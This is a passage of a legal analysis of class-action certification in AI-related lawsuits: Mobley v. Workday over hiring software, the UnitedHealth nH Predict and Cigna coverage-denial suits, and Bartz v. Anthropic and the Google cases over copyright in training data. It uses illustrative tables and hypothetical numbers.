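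Workday's broadest objection was that it makes no recommendations, so nobody could have been denied one. Lin quoted Workday's website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations" (ML is machine learning). She added that software can take part in a decision without making it. If an employer used Workday's software only to apply a rule the employer had set, such as rejecting everyone unwilling to relocate, Workday would be no more responsible than a maker of spreadsheet software.

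The order was a limited victory for Mobley because the standard was lenient. Courts in the Ninth Circuit usually decide in two steps whether workers are similar enough to sue together. At the first step, Lin asked only whether Mobley had made "substantial allegations" that one policy affected everyone, which is close to asking whether the claim is plausible. Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called this a "low bar." The order's only direct effect is that potential members receive notice of the suit. Mobley did not have to show that common questions predominate, or even that the software works the same way for all employers. Lin said Workday could present evidence on that point later.

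Workday asked for a stricter test because the two sides had already exchanged some evidence. Lin refused, partly because under that test companies could hold back important documents until after they won the early ruling.

### Who belongs to the group

In July 2025 Lin ruled that the collective also included people assessed using the HiredScore features. Workday had argued that HiredScore was a separate product built on different technology, and that Workday had bought HiredScore only after Mobley sued. Lin put off deciding whether the scoring methods differed too much, PPC Land reported.

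Lin also had to find a way to identify members. Most applicants don't know whether software scored them, and Workday said that the application data belonged to its customers. In August 2025, she proposed a staged process in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Tentative Ruling*. Applicants would list the employers they had applied to, and an independent administrator would check those names against a list of employers that had enabled the AI features. Applicants with a match could opt in, and the lawyers would then ask the employers how the software had rated each applicant. Before final certification, the plaintiffs would have to show that the AI had not recommended them.

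The deadline for joining was March 7, 2026, according to a press release carried by the radio station KCCR. More than 15,000 people joined. Workday had warned that the notice could reach hundreds of millions of people, but Lin thought this estimate ignored the limits in her definition. Even if only 10 million people were eligible, 15,000 would be fewer than 2 in every 1,000. Low participation is a drawback of opt-in procedures and a reason for plaintiffs to prefer a class action.

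### The request for a class action

On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). Their proposed classes cover race, sex, age and disability. They must now satisfy Rule 23, which for a damages class includes predominance, a requirement Lin did not impose in 2025.

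In June 2026, Lin kept the plaintiffs' claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The ruling may help the plaintiffs avoid one of the problems in *Amchem*, where members' claims fell under different state laws, if California law can cover applicants across the country. Their lawyers could be a weaker point, since Rule 23 also requires adequate representation. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that Lin had accused the lawyers of unreasonable delays. They disputed the accusation in January while negotiating for the AARP Foundation and others to join them.

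Workday responded on November 10, 2026, with two filings, one opposing the class action and the other asking Lin to decertify the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes both. Workday's objections concern the AI tools, what its customers did with them, and gaps in the plaintiffs' evidence.

### Differences between the tools

Workday argues that the plaintiffs have grouped different products together. Two companies built the three features and trained them on different data, so evidence that Spotlight favors younger applicants would prove nothing about Candidate Skills Match. Workday relies on differences between systems, and none of the reported objections is that a tool gives the same application different scores on different days.

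Lin could largely deal with this by certifying a separate class for each tool. Every applicant labeled by Candidate Skills Match would then have faced the same test. The employment law firm Seyfarth complained in its *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) that most of Lin's 2025 order discusses an "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The criticism is fair, because the phrase makes three products sound like one. But it supports splitting the group, and does not show that applicants assessed by the same tool lack a common question.

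The plaintiffs' own theory may cause them more trouble, because software that learned from each employer's existing staff could have learned a different bias at each company, or none. A hospital with many older nurses and a software firm with a young staff would then have been using different tests. The plaintiffs' best answer is that Workday chose this training method for every employer and that the net effect harmed older applicants. That fits the reasoning in Lin's 2025 order, though Workday could reply that it shares the blame with each employer whose hiring record shaped the results.

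Workday's 2025 brief against the collective gives some support for a common test. In it, Workday wrote that all its recruiting customers buy the same "off the shelf" product, like buyers of Microsoft Word. Workday was arguing that customers run the software themselves, but a product that is identical when it leaves Workday is also easier to test for everyone. An expert could submit the same résumé with different graduation years and see whether the label changes. Since the proposed classes span six years, the expert would need to repeat the test on any version Workday replaced during that time.

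### Differences between the employers

Workday has a stronger argument about how customers use the software, because each employer decides whether to turn a feature on, how to configure it and what to do with the results. The proposed classes cover thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers.

The large number of openings creates a statistical problem that the plaintiffs cannot solve by adding everyone together. Suppose the software treats the two age groups exactly alike within each job, but older people tend to apply for a more competitive one:

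| Job | Applicants under 40 | Labeled "strong" | Applicants 40 and over | Labeled "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior manager | 100 | 10 | 900 | 90 |
| Sales assistant | 900 | 450 | 100 | 50 |
| Both jobs | 1,000 | 460 | 1,000 | 140 |

Each age group has a 10% chance of a "strong" label for the manager's job and a 50% chance for the sales job, but in the combined figures 46% of the younger applicants got the label, compared with 14% of the older ones. Workday would be right to object to a study that reported only the combined figures. One expert can avoid this problem for the whole class by comparing applicants for the same opening and then combining the results. A similar study could group employers by how they configured the software. Differences among jobs and employers make the statistics harder but don't necessarily require individual trials.

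Human decisions are a more serious obstacle. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday says in the new filings that it only supplies software and that its customers' own staff decide whom to reject. In its 2025 brief, Workday said that some customers read every application, some reject applicants in batches, and others look only at people with a personal recommendation. The label did not harm an applicant if the recruiter never looked at it.

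In the earlier example, 450 of every 1,000 younger applicants and 300 of every 1,000 older ones are labeled "strong." If the two groups are equally qualified, and an employer interviews 20% of those labeled "strong" and 10% of the rest, it will interview 145 of the younger applicants (90 plus 55) and 130 of the older ones (60 plus 70). The labels therefore lead to 15 fewer interviews for older applicants than for younger ones. An employer that ignores the labels and interviews 14% of everyone will interview 140 from each group, so the labels do not reduce its older applicants' chances.

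At the first employer, 870 older applicants got no interview, but only 15 of them missed out because of the software, and nobody can tell which 15. The example shows why the plaintiffs do better asking Lin to order changes to the software than asking for money. Everyone whose label the employer saw can say that the software put them at a disadvantage, and in 2025 Lin accepted that kind of injury as enough to seek a court order. Claims for money would face the obstacles from *Wal-Mart* and *TransUnion*, because the other 855 would have been turned down anyway.

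Workday also uses the point about human deciders to dispute its own liability. It is a defendant because it allegedly acted as the employers' agent, and it argues that a court can decide whether it did so only by asking, job by job, what each employer had delegated to it. If Lin agrees, the individual questions will affect whether Workday is liable at all, as well as how much anyone receives. The plaintiffs' best answer is that employers delegate part of the screening whenever they turn on a feature that rates applicants and then use the ratings. That would make delegation largely a question about how the product works. This answer is reasonable for employers that relied on the ratings, but does not cover those that turned the feature on and ignored the ratings.

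Workday blames the employers, and an employer might blame the software. Since October 2026, a new Connecticut law has barred employers from defending themselves against state discrimination claims by pointing to their use of automated hiring technology, according to Mills. The provision does not address vendors that blame their customers.

Defendants in the litigation over RealPage's rent-setting software also argued that it only made recommendations. Tenants alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their rents and accepted its suggested prices 80% to 90% of the time. A federal judge in Nashville let the main antitrust claim go ahead in December 2023, although landlords were free to reject the suggestions. In October 2025 more than two dozen defendants agreed to pay a total of over $141 million, including $50 million from the apartment manager Greystar, before the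 judge had ruled on a contested request for class certification. The next month RealPage agreed to settle a separate suit by the US Justice Department and to limit how its software uses competitors' private data. The tenants had an advantage over Mobley because, if the software raised rents across a city, most tenants there probably paid a little more, and an estimated average increase is some evidence of what each of them lost. An average effect on hiring would not show which rejected applicants lost a job because of the software.

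### Gaps in the evidence

Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened the applications of the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who opted in. Objections of this kind, which have little to do with variation, are its most damaging. Applying to an employer that had enabled a feature does not prove that the feature was used on the application, since the employer might have used it for only some openings. The plaintiffs can reply that the employers hold these records and Workday's systems store them. Workday told Lin in 2025 that, if a customer consented, it could look up the score that Candidate Skills Match had given an applicant. Still, Lin warned the plaintiffs in August 2025 that they would have to prove that the features were used on their applications. *Tyson* does not help them much, because the sample in that case estimated how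 long workers took to do something they all did, while here it is uncertain whether the features were used on a given person's application.

Workday says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on what caused any disparity. Without ages, nobody can fill in a table like the one above. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years or work history could stand in for age when the parties looked for people to notify. An expert might use them here too, though with some errors. If the plaintiffs have no such analysis, they are missing the first of the three things they must prove.

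In 2025 Lin wrote that if Mobley failed to prove disparate impact, he would fail for everyone, which is no reason to make people sue separately. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Tyson*. By that logic, an expert report that lacks age data is a reason for Workday to win the whole case, not to break up the group. But Lin also wrote that the second step requires "a more exacting look" at the evidence. If the plaintiffs cannot show that one system affected them all, she may find that their claims have no common basis.

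Finally, Workday points to the plaintiffs' own declarations, which describe the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 others that had not. This looks like strong evidence that the software made no difference, because the second group shows roughly what happens without it.

But most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or fewer than 8 offers for every 100 applications, according to figures that the plaintiffs took from a Workday witness. With so many rejections, unsuccessful applicants would tell similar stories whether or not the software was biased. In the earlier example, bias reduced an older applicant's chance of an interview from 14.5% to 13%, a difference that nobody would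 notice from their own experience. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advanced at the same employer before and after it turned the feature on. The comparison in Workday's filing is therefore weak evidence that the software is unbiased, but it also shows that the plaintiffs cannot establish causation with personal accounts.

### What Lin could order

Workday wants Lin to dismiss the opt-in plaintiffs' claims without prejudice, which would leave each of them free to sue alone. Most of these claims would cost more to litigate than they are worth, so the plaintiffs would probably not refile many of them.

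The judge also has intermediate options. She could limit the collective to people with a record of being scored, or certify a class for one tool and reject the others. She could certify a class under Rule 23(b)(2) to seek changes to the software, where differences in what each applicant lost would matter much less. She could also certify an issue class to resolve whether a particular tool disadvantages older applicants and leave everything else to separate suits. On the evidence Workday describes, a nationwide damages class looks unlikely. A class seeking changes to a single tool is far more plausible, provided the plaintiffs can produce the age data.

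Applicants suing Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, chose a claim that avoids most of these problems. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, they allege that the company profiled and scored job seekers without properly telling them. They rely on consumer-reporting law, which governs companies that gather information about people and sell it to others. If Eightfold had a duty to tell applicants and did not, it wronged those with high and low scores in the same way, whatever the employer then decided.

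## Insurance claims denied with an algorithm: UnitedHealth and its precedent

Some patients suing health insurers, like the applicants suing Eightfold, complain about a step allegedly skipped for everyone. Medical need varies, so an outcome claim, which alleges that the insurer refused care it owed, depends on each patient's condition. A process claim avoids this problem by challenging how the insurer decided, such as its use of software to make a decision that the policy reserved for a doctor. Patients are now bringing a process claim against UnitedHealth over software called nH Predict. An older case against one of its subsidiaries shows the limits a court will put on such claims.

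### Wit v. United Behavioral Health

*Wit* was filed in 2014 against United Behavioral Health (UBH), which decides claims for mental health and addiction treatment under employers' health plans. UBH's clinicians used written guidelines, not AI, and UBH applied the same guidelines to every plan. The guidelines were therefore about as uniform as software, although the class members may have belonged to as many as 3,000 plans, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (2023).

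The plans covered treatment only if it was consistent with generally accepted standards of care, and the patients said the guidelines were stricter than those standards. A 2014 rule, for instance, allowed admission only if "acute changes" in a patient's condition ruled out less intensive treatment.

To sue as a class, the patients told the trial judge, Joseph Spero, that they would not ask him to decide whether the plans owed anyone benefits. They asked instead for reprocessing, an order that makes an insurer decide old claims again under the correct rules. Reprocessing leaves the medical question to the insurer's reviewers, so the court does not have to read thousands of medical files.

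Spero certified three classes in 2016 and ruled for the patients in 2019, after a ten-day trial without a jury. He found that UBH's guidelines were stricter than accepted standards in eight ways and that its financial interests had influenced them. In November 2020 he ordered UBH to reprocess about 67,000 claims from 50,000 patients, half of them children, according to The Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group that filed briefs supporting the patients. He also appointed a special master to supervise the company for ten years. The Ninth Circuit suspended the reprocessing in February 2021, before UBH had argued its appeal, according to Manatt's *Unprecedented Claims Reprocessing Order Stayed Pending Appeal to the Ninth Circuit*.

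### What the Ninth Circuit left standing

The same three appeals judges issued opinions in March 2022, January 2023 and August 2023, each replacing the one before. The last reversed certification of the classes claiming benefits. The judges reasoned that a patient suing alone could get a claim reprocessed only by showing that UBH had applied a faulty rule to it and that the correct rule might have changed the result.

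The classes were broader than that, covering everyone whose denial relied at least partly on the guidelines, although the patients had challenged only some of the provisions. For example, no one disputed the rule that a provider must have the right license for the treatment, but patients whom UBH denied under that rule were still in the class. Other patients may have received letters that cited the guidelines although UBH had a separate, valid reason to refuse, so reprocessing their claims could be a "useless formality." By including these people, Spero had given class members a right they did not have individually, which the Rules Enabling Act, the law behind the back-pay ruling in *Wal-Mart*, forbids.

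The reversal is narrower than it may look, because the Ninth Circuit required patients only to connect the flaw in the process to their own claims, not to prove that UBH owed them treatment. In April 2025 another judge in Spero's court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, modified the definition of a similar class and kept it certified (*Order Denying Motion to Decertify and Granting Motion to Modify*, 2025). That case involved the same insurer and the same lawyers.

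The correction came too late for the *Wit* patients. Spero thought they could try again with their benefits claim, but in September 2024 the Ninth Circuit ordered him to enter judgment for UBH on it (*United Behavioral Health v. United States District Court*, 2024).

The patients' other claim survived, which was that UBH had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to run the plans loyally and carefully for their members. The appeals judges left those classes in place only because UBH had not properly contested them, so *Wit* is weak authority for certifying such a class over a defendant's objection. According to Wille's *United Behavioral Health Patients' Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*, Spero held in August 2025 that the claim could still rest on disloyalty and carelessness, but no longer on a failure to follow the plans' terms.

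In February 2026 Spero replaced his 2020 order with an *Amended Remedies Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). It permanently bars UBH from using the old guidelines to judge whether treatment meets accepted standards. For five years, any new criteria UBH adopts for that purpose must accurately reflect those standards. The order does not reopen any past denial. The patients' lawyers then asked for up to nearly $33 million in fees and expenses, after spending more than 35,000 hours on the case over 12 years, according to Bloomberg Law's *United Patients Seek Hefty Fee Award in Coverage Guidelines Spat* (2026).

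### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

*Lokken*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, concerns Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans that older Americans can choose instead of government-run Medicare. The plans pay for stays in skilled nursing facilities, where many patients recover after leaving the hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict to estimate how long each patient would need to stay from the records of earlier patients.

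The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict's estimate of a patient's length of stay to stop paying, even when the patient's own doctors wanted treatment to continue. They also say managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who did not. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The complaint's best-known figures are a 90% error rate, which is the share of appealed denials that a reviewer reversed, and an appeal rate of about 0.2%. If UnitedHealth denied 100,000 claims, these figures would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. They are weak evidence about the other 99,800 denials, because patients choose whether to appeal, and those with the strongest cases may be more likely to do so. If 20% of the other denials were wrong, the overall error rate would be about 20%. A court would need a random sample, like the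 one in *Hilao*, to find the overall rate.

The surviving claims do not depend on the error rate. In 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several state-law claims because federal law overrides them, but he kept the claims for breach of contract and of the implied duty of good faith (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth's Evidence of Coverage, the document that sets out members' benefits, said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. Tunheim thought the court could decide whether the company had kept that promise without applying the Medicare Act. He later limited the contract claims to breaches of the Evidence of Coverage.

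UnitedHealth then asked to start with evidence about only the named plaintiffs and to seek judgment before the court considered anyone else's case. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). In March 2026 she ordered the company to hand over documents going back to 2017, two years before it adopted nH Predict. They cover how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how naviHealth evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. She noted a Senate investigation's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and the tool.

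Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to produce the tool's source code, its data or the medical guidelines behind it, because she was not persuaded that they mattered to the contract claims. This makes sense for a claim about how decisions were made. If UnitedHealth promised that a physician would decide coverage but let software decide instead, it broke that promise even if the software was accurate. Patients trying to prove that the estimates were wrong would need those materials.

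No judge has yet ruled on certification. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) requires the plaintiffs to file their request by December 31, 2026, and UnitedHealth to respond by March 4, 2027. The case should be ready for trial around December 2027.

### Did everyone go through the same process?

A claim about the process is common to the class only if the same process was used for all its members. UnitedHealth says that thousands of medical directors and care coordinators took part in decisions to end coverage. If each of them weighed the algorithm's estimate differently alongside other facts, the patients would be in much the same position as the women in *Wal-Mart*, whose managers had all used their own judgment.

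It is also unclear what counts as a physician's decision. A doctor who spends half an hour on a file and agrees with the estimate has clearly made one, and a doctor who approves a batch of denials without opening the files probably has not, but many cases could lie in between. The alleged 1% target therefore matters more to certification than the algorithm. If managers enforced it everywhere, the plaintiffs could show with one set of documents that reviewers were not free to decide, but if it was loose or varied by region, UnitedHealth could demand a separate inquiry into each review.

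The plaintiffs will also need records showing whose coverage ended this way. In March 2026 another judge in the same Minnesota court refused to certify a class of patients suing a different UnitedHealth unit over HIV prevention care. Their expert tried to identify class members by inferring from claims data why doctors had ordered certain tests, but the judge found this method unreliable, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth Unit Defeats Class Bid Over HIV Prevention Coverage* (2026). The *Lokken* plaintiffs should find it easier to identify members if naviHealth kept each patient's estimate with the notice ending coverage.

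The same problem arose among the named plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, a similar suit in California. They allege that Cigna used software called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis," to reject claims in bulk without the individual review that state law requires. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Judge Dale Drozd accepted Cigna's argument that three of them, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment. The case has not reached certification. By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the two sides were sharing witness interviews with a parallel class action in Connecticut, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

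### One group of patients under both theories

Suppose an insurer promises that a physician will decide every claim, but stops paying for 1,000 nursing home patients on the dates its software predicted. A physician reviews 200 of the files and agrees with the software. For the other 800, a clerk copies the software's date. Of those 800 patients, 100 had already used up the 100 days of care the policy covers. Everyone whose coverage ended too early lost ten days of care worth $4,000.

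| What happened | Patients | Process claim | Outcome claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician reviewed, coverage rightly ended | 170 | No | No |
| Physician reviewed, coverage wrongly ended | 30 | No | Yes |
| No physician, 100-day limit already reached | 100 | Promise broken, but nothing to review | No |
| No physician, coverage rightly ended | 400 | Yes | No |
| No physician, coverage wrongly ended | 300 | Yes | Yes |

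The outcome claim belongs to 330 patients, and identifying them would require going through the medical records. Each would have to prove they needed more care, and the insurer could dispute every case with its own doctor. The remedy is $4,000 each, or $1.32 million in total. A medical expert could easily cost more than that per patient, so few would sue alone. A court would also be unlikely to certify them as a class.

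The process claim belongs to the 800 patients whose files no physician reviewed. They can prove it with the policy, the clerks' instructions and the insurer's records. If the remedy is reprocessing, *Wit* suggests excluding the 100 who had reached the limit, since a new review could not help them. A computer can identify them from billing data. The insurer's physicians would then review 700 files and, if they did so properly, the insurer would pay 300 patients a total of $1.2 million. A class of all 1,000 patients would repeat the mistake in *Wit*, because 200 of them received the review they were promised.

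The 30 patients whose physician made a mistake get nothing from the process claim, because the insurer kept its promise to them. The court also could not skip the new reviews and award each of the 700 patients the average of $1,714. That would be "Trial by Formula," because the insurer owed 400 of them nothing for care.

### Putting a price on the missing review

Reprocessing may not be available in *Lokken*, a contract case, because it grew out of federal employee benefits law, under which courts sometimes send a claim back to the plan for another decision. It would also come late for many patients. A new review could lead to repayment for a family that covered the nursing home bill itself, but it could not give treatment to someone who went home early or has since died.

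The *Lokken* plaintiffs instead want money for overpayment. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (Riebel, Asp, Morbey and colleagues, 2026) argues that members paid for insurance that included review by medical staff, and that a plan without it was worth less. As a fallback, the plaintiffs seek compensation for the harm that the broken promises caused.

If the invented insurer had 100,000 members and the promised review was worth $30 a year to each, it would owe $3 million for each year. The court would not have to examine medical files, and even members who never needed a nursing home could claim. The theory also overcomes the objection that some class members were not injured, because anyone who paid too much lost money. Unfair handling of a claim was a concrete enough injury for the court orders sought in *Wit*, but after *TransUnion* the risk of losing benefits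 is, on its own, a poor basis for damages.

But a patient who lost $4,000 would receive only $30 a year. Since people usually cannot sue twice over the same breach, accepting the class's result might end that patient's larger claim. A judge could reasonably ask whether members with such different losses should have the same representatives. The patient could opt out, but would then face the cost of suing alone.

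Overpayment may also be hard to prove. Many Medicare Advantage plans charge no premium beyond the standard premium members pay to Medicare, so an expert would have to explain what those members overpaid UnitedHealth. Under *Comcast*, the estimate must separate the value of the promised review from the value of everything else in the plan.

In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense, the filed-rate doctrine, which bars courts from awarding damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. Medicare's regulators review the bids on which plans base their premiums. The plaintiffs reply that the request came too late and that they object to UnitedHealth's failure to deliver a service, not to the approved price. If the judge accepts the defense, the plaintiffs would have to seek compensation for each patient's losses instead, which would raise the medical questions again.

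Tunheim could still certify an issue class to decide whether UnitedHealth let nH Predict make decisions it had promised physicians would make. But for a patient who lost ten days of care, proving the loss afterward might cost more than the claim is worth.

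## Copyright claims over training and over outputs: Bartz v. Anthropic

Copyright owners who sue AI companies have a choice much like the one facing UnitedHealth's patients. They can bring a training claim over something the company did once to everybody's work, alleging that it copied books or images without permission to build a model, or an output claim, alleging that the finished model produces text or images too close to an existing work.

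Suppose a company trains a model on 100,000 novels. Its download records could prove the copying of all 100,000 at once. To prove an output claim, the novelists would have to show which books the model reproduces, how closely, and in response to which prompts. Training claims therefore suit a class action much better, provided someone can identify whose works the company copied.

Copyright class actions have never been easy, since each work has its own owner, contracts and registration. White & Case's *The sleeping bear of AI litigation is starting to wake up* (2025) describes judges as historically skeptical of them. It also reports a spike in proposed classes after language models arrived, and around 47 copyright suits against AI companies by the end of June 2025.

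### Pirated books and purchased books

In August 2024 the writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot. In early 2021 an Anthropic co-founder had downloaded Books3, a set of 196,640 pirated text files. Later that year he copied about five million files from a pirate library called Library Genesis (LibGen), and in 2022 Anthropic took two million more from the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). From 2024 the company bought and scanned printed books instead.

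In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled on Anthropic's defense of fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. He found that training chatbots on copyrighted books was legal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Judge approves $1.5B copyright settlement between AI company Anthropic and authors*. He also found that Anthropic could lawfully scan books it had purchased. In his view Anthropic was liable for the pirated copies whether or not it had trained on them, and buying a printed copy later did not change that. The writers had not alleged that Claude's answers reproduced their books.

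The ruling removed the broadest part of the writers' case but made the rest easier to bring as a class action. The remaining claim was about Anthropic downloading millions of books on a few occasions, so the court did not have to decide whether a particular book had influenced Claude or whether Claude had reduced its author's sales.

### The classes Alsup accepted and refused

The writers proposed one class for the scanned books and two alternative classes for the pirated ones, covering either Books3 or the two pirate libraries. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Class Certification* (2025), Alsup certified only the owners of books from LibGen and PiLiMi. Each condition in his definition settled a question that could otherwise have differed from book to book:

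| Condition for membership | Question it settled |
|---|---|
| The book has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent number | Which work, and which edition, Anthropic copied |
| Someone registered the copyright within five years of publication | Whether the copyright is valid, since the law then presumes so |
| The registration came before the download, or within three months of publication | What the owner can recover without proving a loss |
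| The member owns the right to make copies, or earns royalties from it | Who can sue, as opposed to owners of film or translation rights |

The third condition matters most for predominance. Owners who register in time can choose statutory damages, which a jury sets for each work within a fixed range. The minimum is ordinarily $750 but drops to $200 for someone who reasonably believed the copying was fair, and the maximum for willful copying is $150,000. The jury considers the copier's state of mind and the need for deterrence, among other things, and Alsup saw no evidence that Anthropic's state of mind had differed from one book to another. Because they could seek statutory damages, the writers did not need the kind of damages model that failed in *Comcast*.

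Anthropic's main objection was that it would be extremely difficult to work out which books it had downloaded and who owned them. But it had already needed to identify the books to remove duplicates, because training on many copies of one text made a model memorize the text and perform worse. It also wanted to know which books to buy as replacements for the pirated ones.

Anthropic had downloaded LibGen's catalog along with the files. Each row gave a book's title, author, publisher, year and ISBN, and a hash, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. The same file always produces the same code, so an expert can recompute it to check whether Anthropic received a listed file. Complaints from LibGen's users over several years suggested an error rate below 1%, and Anthropic's expert declined to say whether the rate was higher.

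The writers' expert, Ben Zhao, proposed a finer check for doubtful files. A program would compute a code for every sentence of at least ten words in a known book, then look for the same codes in the pirated file. Matches throughout the file would mean it was the same book, while matches clustered in one place might mean another author had quoted the book.

Books3 came without a catalog. Its file names were often incomplete (one was just "math"), 1,284 files were empty, and 3,750 held only part of a book. Alsup refused to certify a Books3 class because the writers had no convincing way to identify the books quickly. The owners of books in Books3 had suffered much the same wrong as the owners of books in LibGen, and the outcomes differed almost entirely because of the records. He also refused to certify the scanned-books class, because he had already found the scanning lawful.

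Anthropic also invoked the Supreme Court's objection to "Trial by Formula." Alsup replied that the writers would list every book rather than extrapolate from a sample, and that Anthropic could dispute any entry.

Ownership was the weakest part of the plan. Alsup needed several pages to work through the contracts of just three writers. He found that Bartz and Johnson could not represent the class because they had transferred their rights to their own companies, which took their place. He expected few disputes among other members because authors and publishers do business together. He based this prediction on his long experience as a judge, not on evidence about the class, but he required each claimant to notify anyone else with an interest in the book, and he could have decertified the class if the prediction had proved wrong.

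### The settlement

Anthropic warned that the class could demand $150,000 for each of five million books, or $750 billion. Alsup answered that Ninth Circuit precedent bars judges from refusing certification on the ground that the potential liability is enormous. The final list had only 482,460 works, but statutory damages would still have ranged from about $362 million at the ordinary minimum to about $72 billion at the maximum.

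Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review the certification, but the two sides agreed in August 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion before the court had acted. No higher court has therefore reviewed the trial judge's reasons for certifying the largest AI copyright class. The size of the possible award probably influenced the settlement at least as much as the strength of the case. Critics of class actions object to this kind of pressure on defendants, although here the judge had already found the downloading unlawful.

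Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026. According to the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the fund amounts to about $3,000 per work, or four times the ordinary minimum for statutory damages. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 of the works, or 91.3%. Class members made only 350 valid opt-out requests, covering 1,802 works.

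Some estimates put average participation in class settlements below 10%, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog for authors. The list of works helps to explain the higher participation in the Anthropic settlement, because it let the administrator send notices to people connected with 99.5% of the books.

Martínez-Olguín cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101.5 million. After fees and costs, about $3,127 remains for each claimed work, which authors will often have to split equally with their publishers. Anthropic is paying in installments through September 2027. Law firms outside the lead team filed two appeals over fees in August, and a class member who objected to the exclusion of unregistered books filed a third, which could delay payment.

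The objection about registration concerns the main drawback of Alsup's definition, which excluded many authors whose publishers had not registered their books in time. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million files, or nearly 15 for every work on the list, and duplicates account for only part of the gap. The excluded authors gave up nothing in the settlement and can still sue. But without statutory damages they would have to prove an actual loss, which might be little more than the price of one copy, so most of them have negative-value claims.

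The settlement covers only Anthropic's copying before August 25, 2025. Class members keep any claim over what Anthropic did from that date onward, as well as any claim that Claude's outputs infringed their copyrights.

### Google's licenses and missing list

In *In re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, authors and illustrators are suing over training itself, and Google says it has no list of the works it used. The case began in 2023 and is before Judge Eumi Lee in San Jose. In September 2025, she dismissed the claims about ten of Google's AI products because the plaintiffs had not alleged that their works were in the training data, according to Law360's *Artists Want Google To Produce AI Datasets In Copyright Suit*. Claims about six others, including Gemini, went forward.

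The plaintiffs moved for class certification in October 2025 (Joseph Saveri Law Firm, *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Class Certification*, 2025). Their proposal includes several classes, one of them for books, and could cover anyone who owns the copyright in a work that Google trained on. At a four-hour hearing on February 20, 2026, Lee told their lawyers, "I need to know what you are asking me to certify," as Courthouse News Service (2026) reported.

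Google's lawyer, David Kramer, said that the company kept no list of the individual works used to train Gemini, so nobody could tell who belonged to a class. Lesley Weaver, for the plaintiffs, replied that this made no sense and asked for more evidence about the training data. If Lee accepts Google's argument, a developer could make itself harder to sue by keeping poor records. Wage law dealt with that problem in *Tyson* by requiring employers to record hours, but copyright law has no similar rule for training data. (A difficulty over identifying the works also arose in the English case *Getty Images v. Stability AI*.)

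Google also relies on licenses. It argues that it acquired the books and images legitimately, while the plaintiffs say the whole case rests on a single claim of systematic copying without permission (Miller, *Google licensing deals complicate certification of US AI-training case*, 2026). Google's standard terms give it broad rights over content that people upload to its services. Lee said reading the language had "set me on my heels." She also questioned whether sorting thousands of authors and artists into different classes would be practical or even possible (Bloomberg Law, *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit*, 2026).

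Licenses do not always prevent class certification. If a million people accepted the same terms, the answer to whether those terms permit AI training is the same for everyone, and Lee could certify a class for each set of terms. But one work can reach Google by several routes, and some owners have granted other licenses. Kramer said that the illustrator Sarah Andersen had uploaded drawings to Google, licensed work to the toy company Mattel and published on Twitter before registering her copyright. He also said that another plaintiff, Hope Larson, did not own the cover of her graphic novel. Alsup avoided similar questions by limiting his class to registered books from two pirate libraries, which had no licenses to offer.

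Lee did not rule at the hearing. The publishers Hachette and Cengage later moved to withdraw their request to join the case. Google (2026) complained in its July response that they had waited two and a half years before asking to join. In September, seven textbook authors asked to lead their own subclass.

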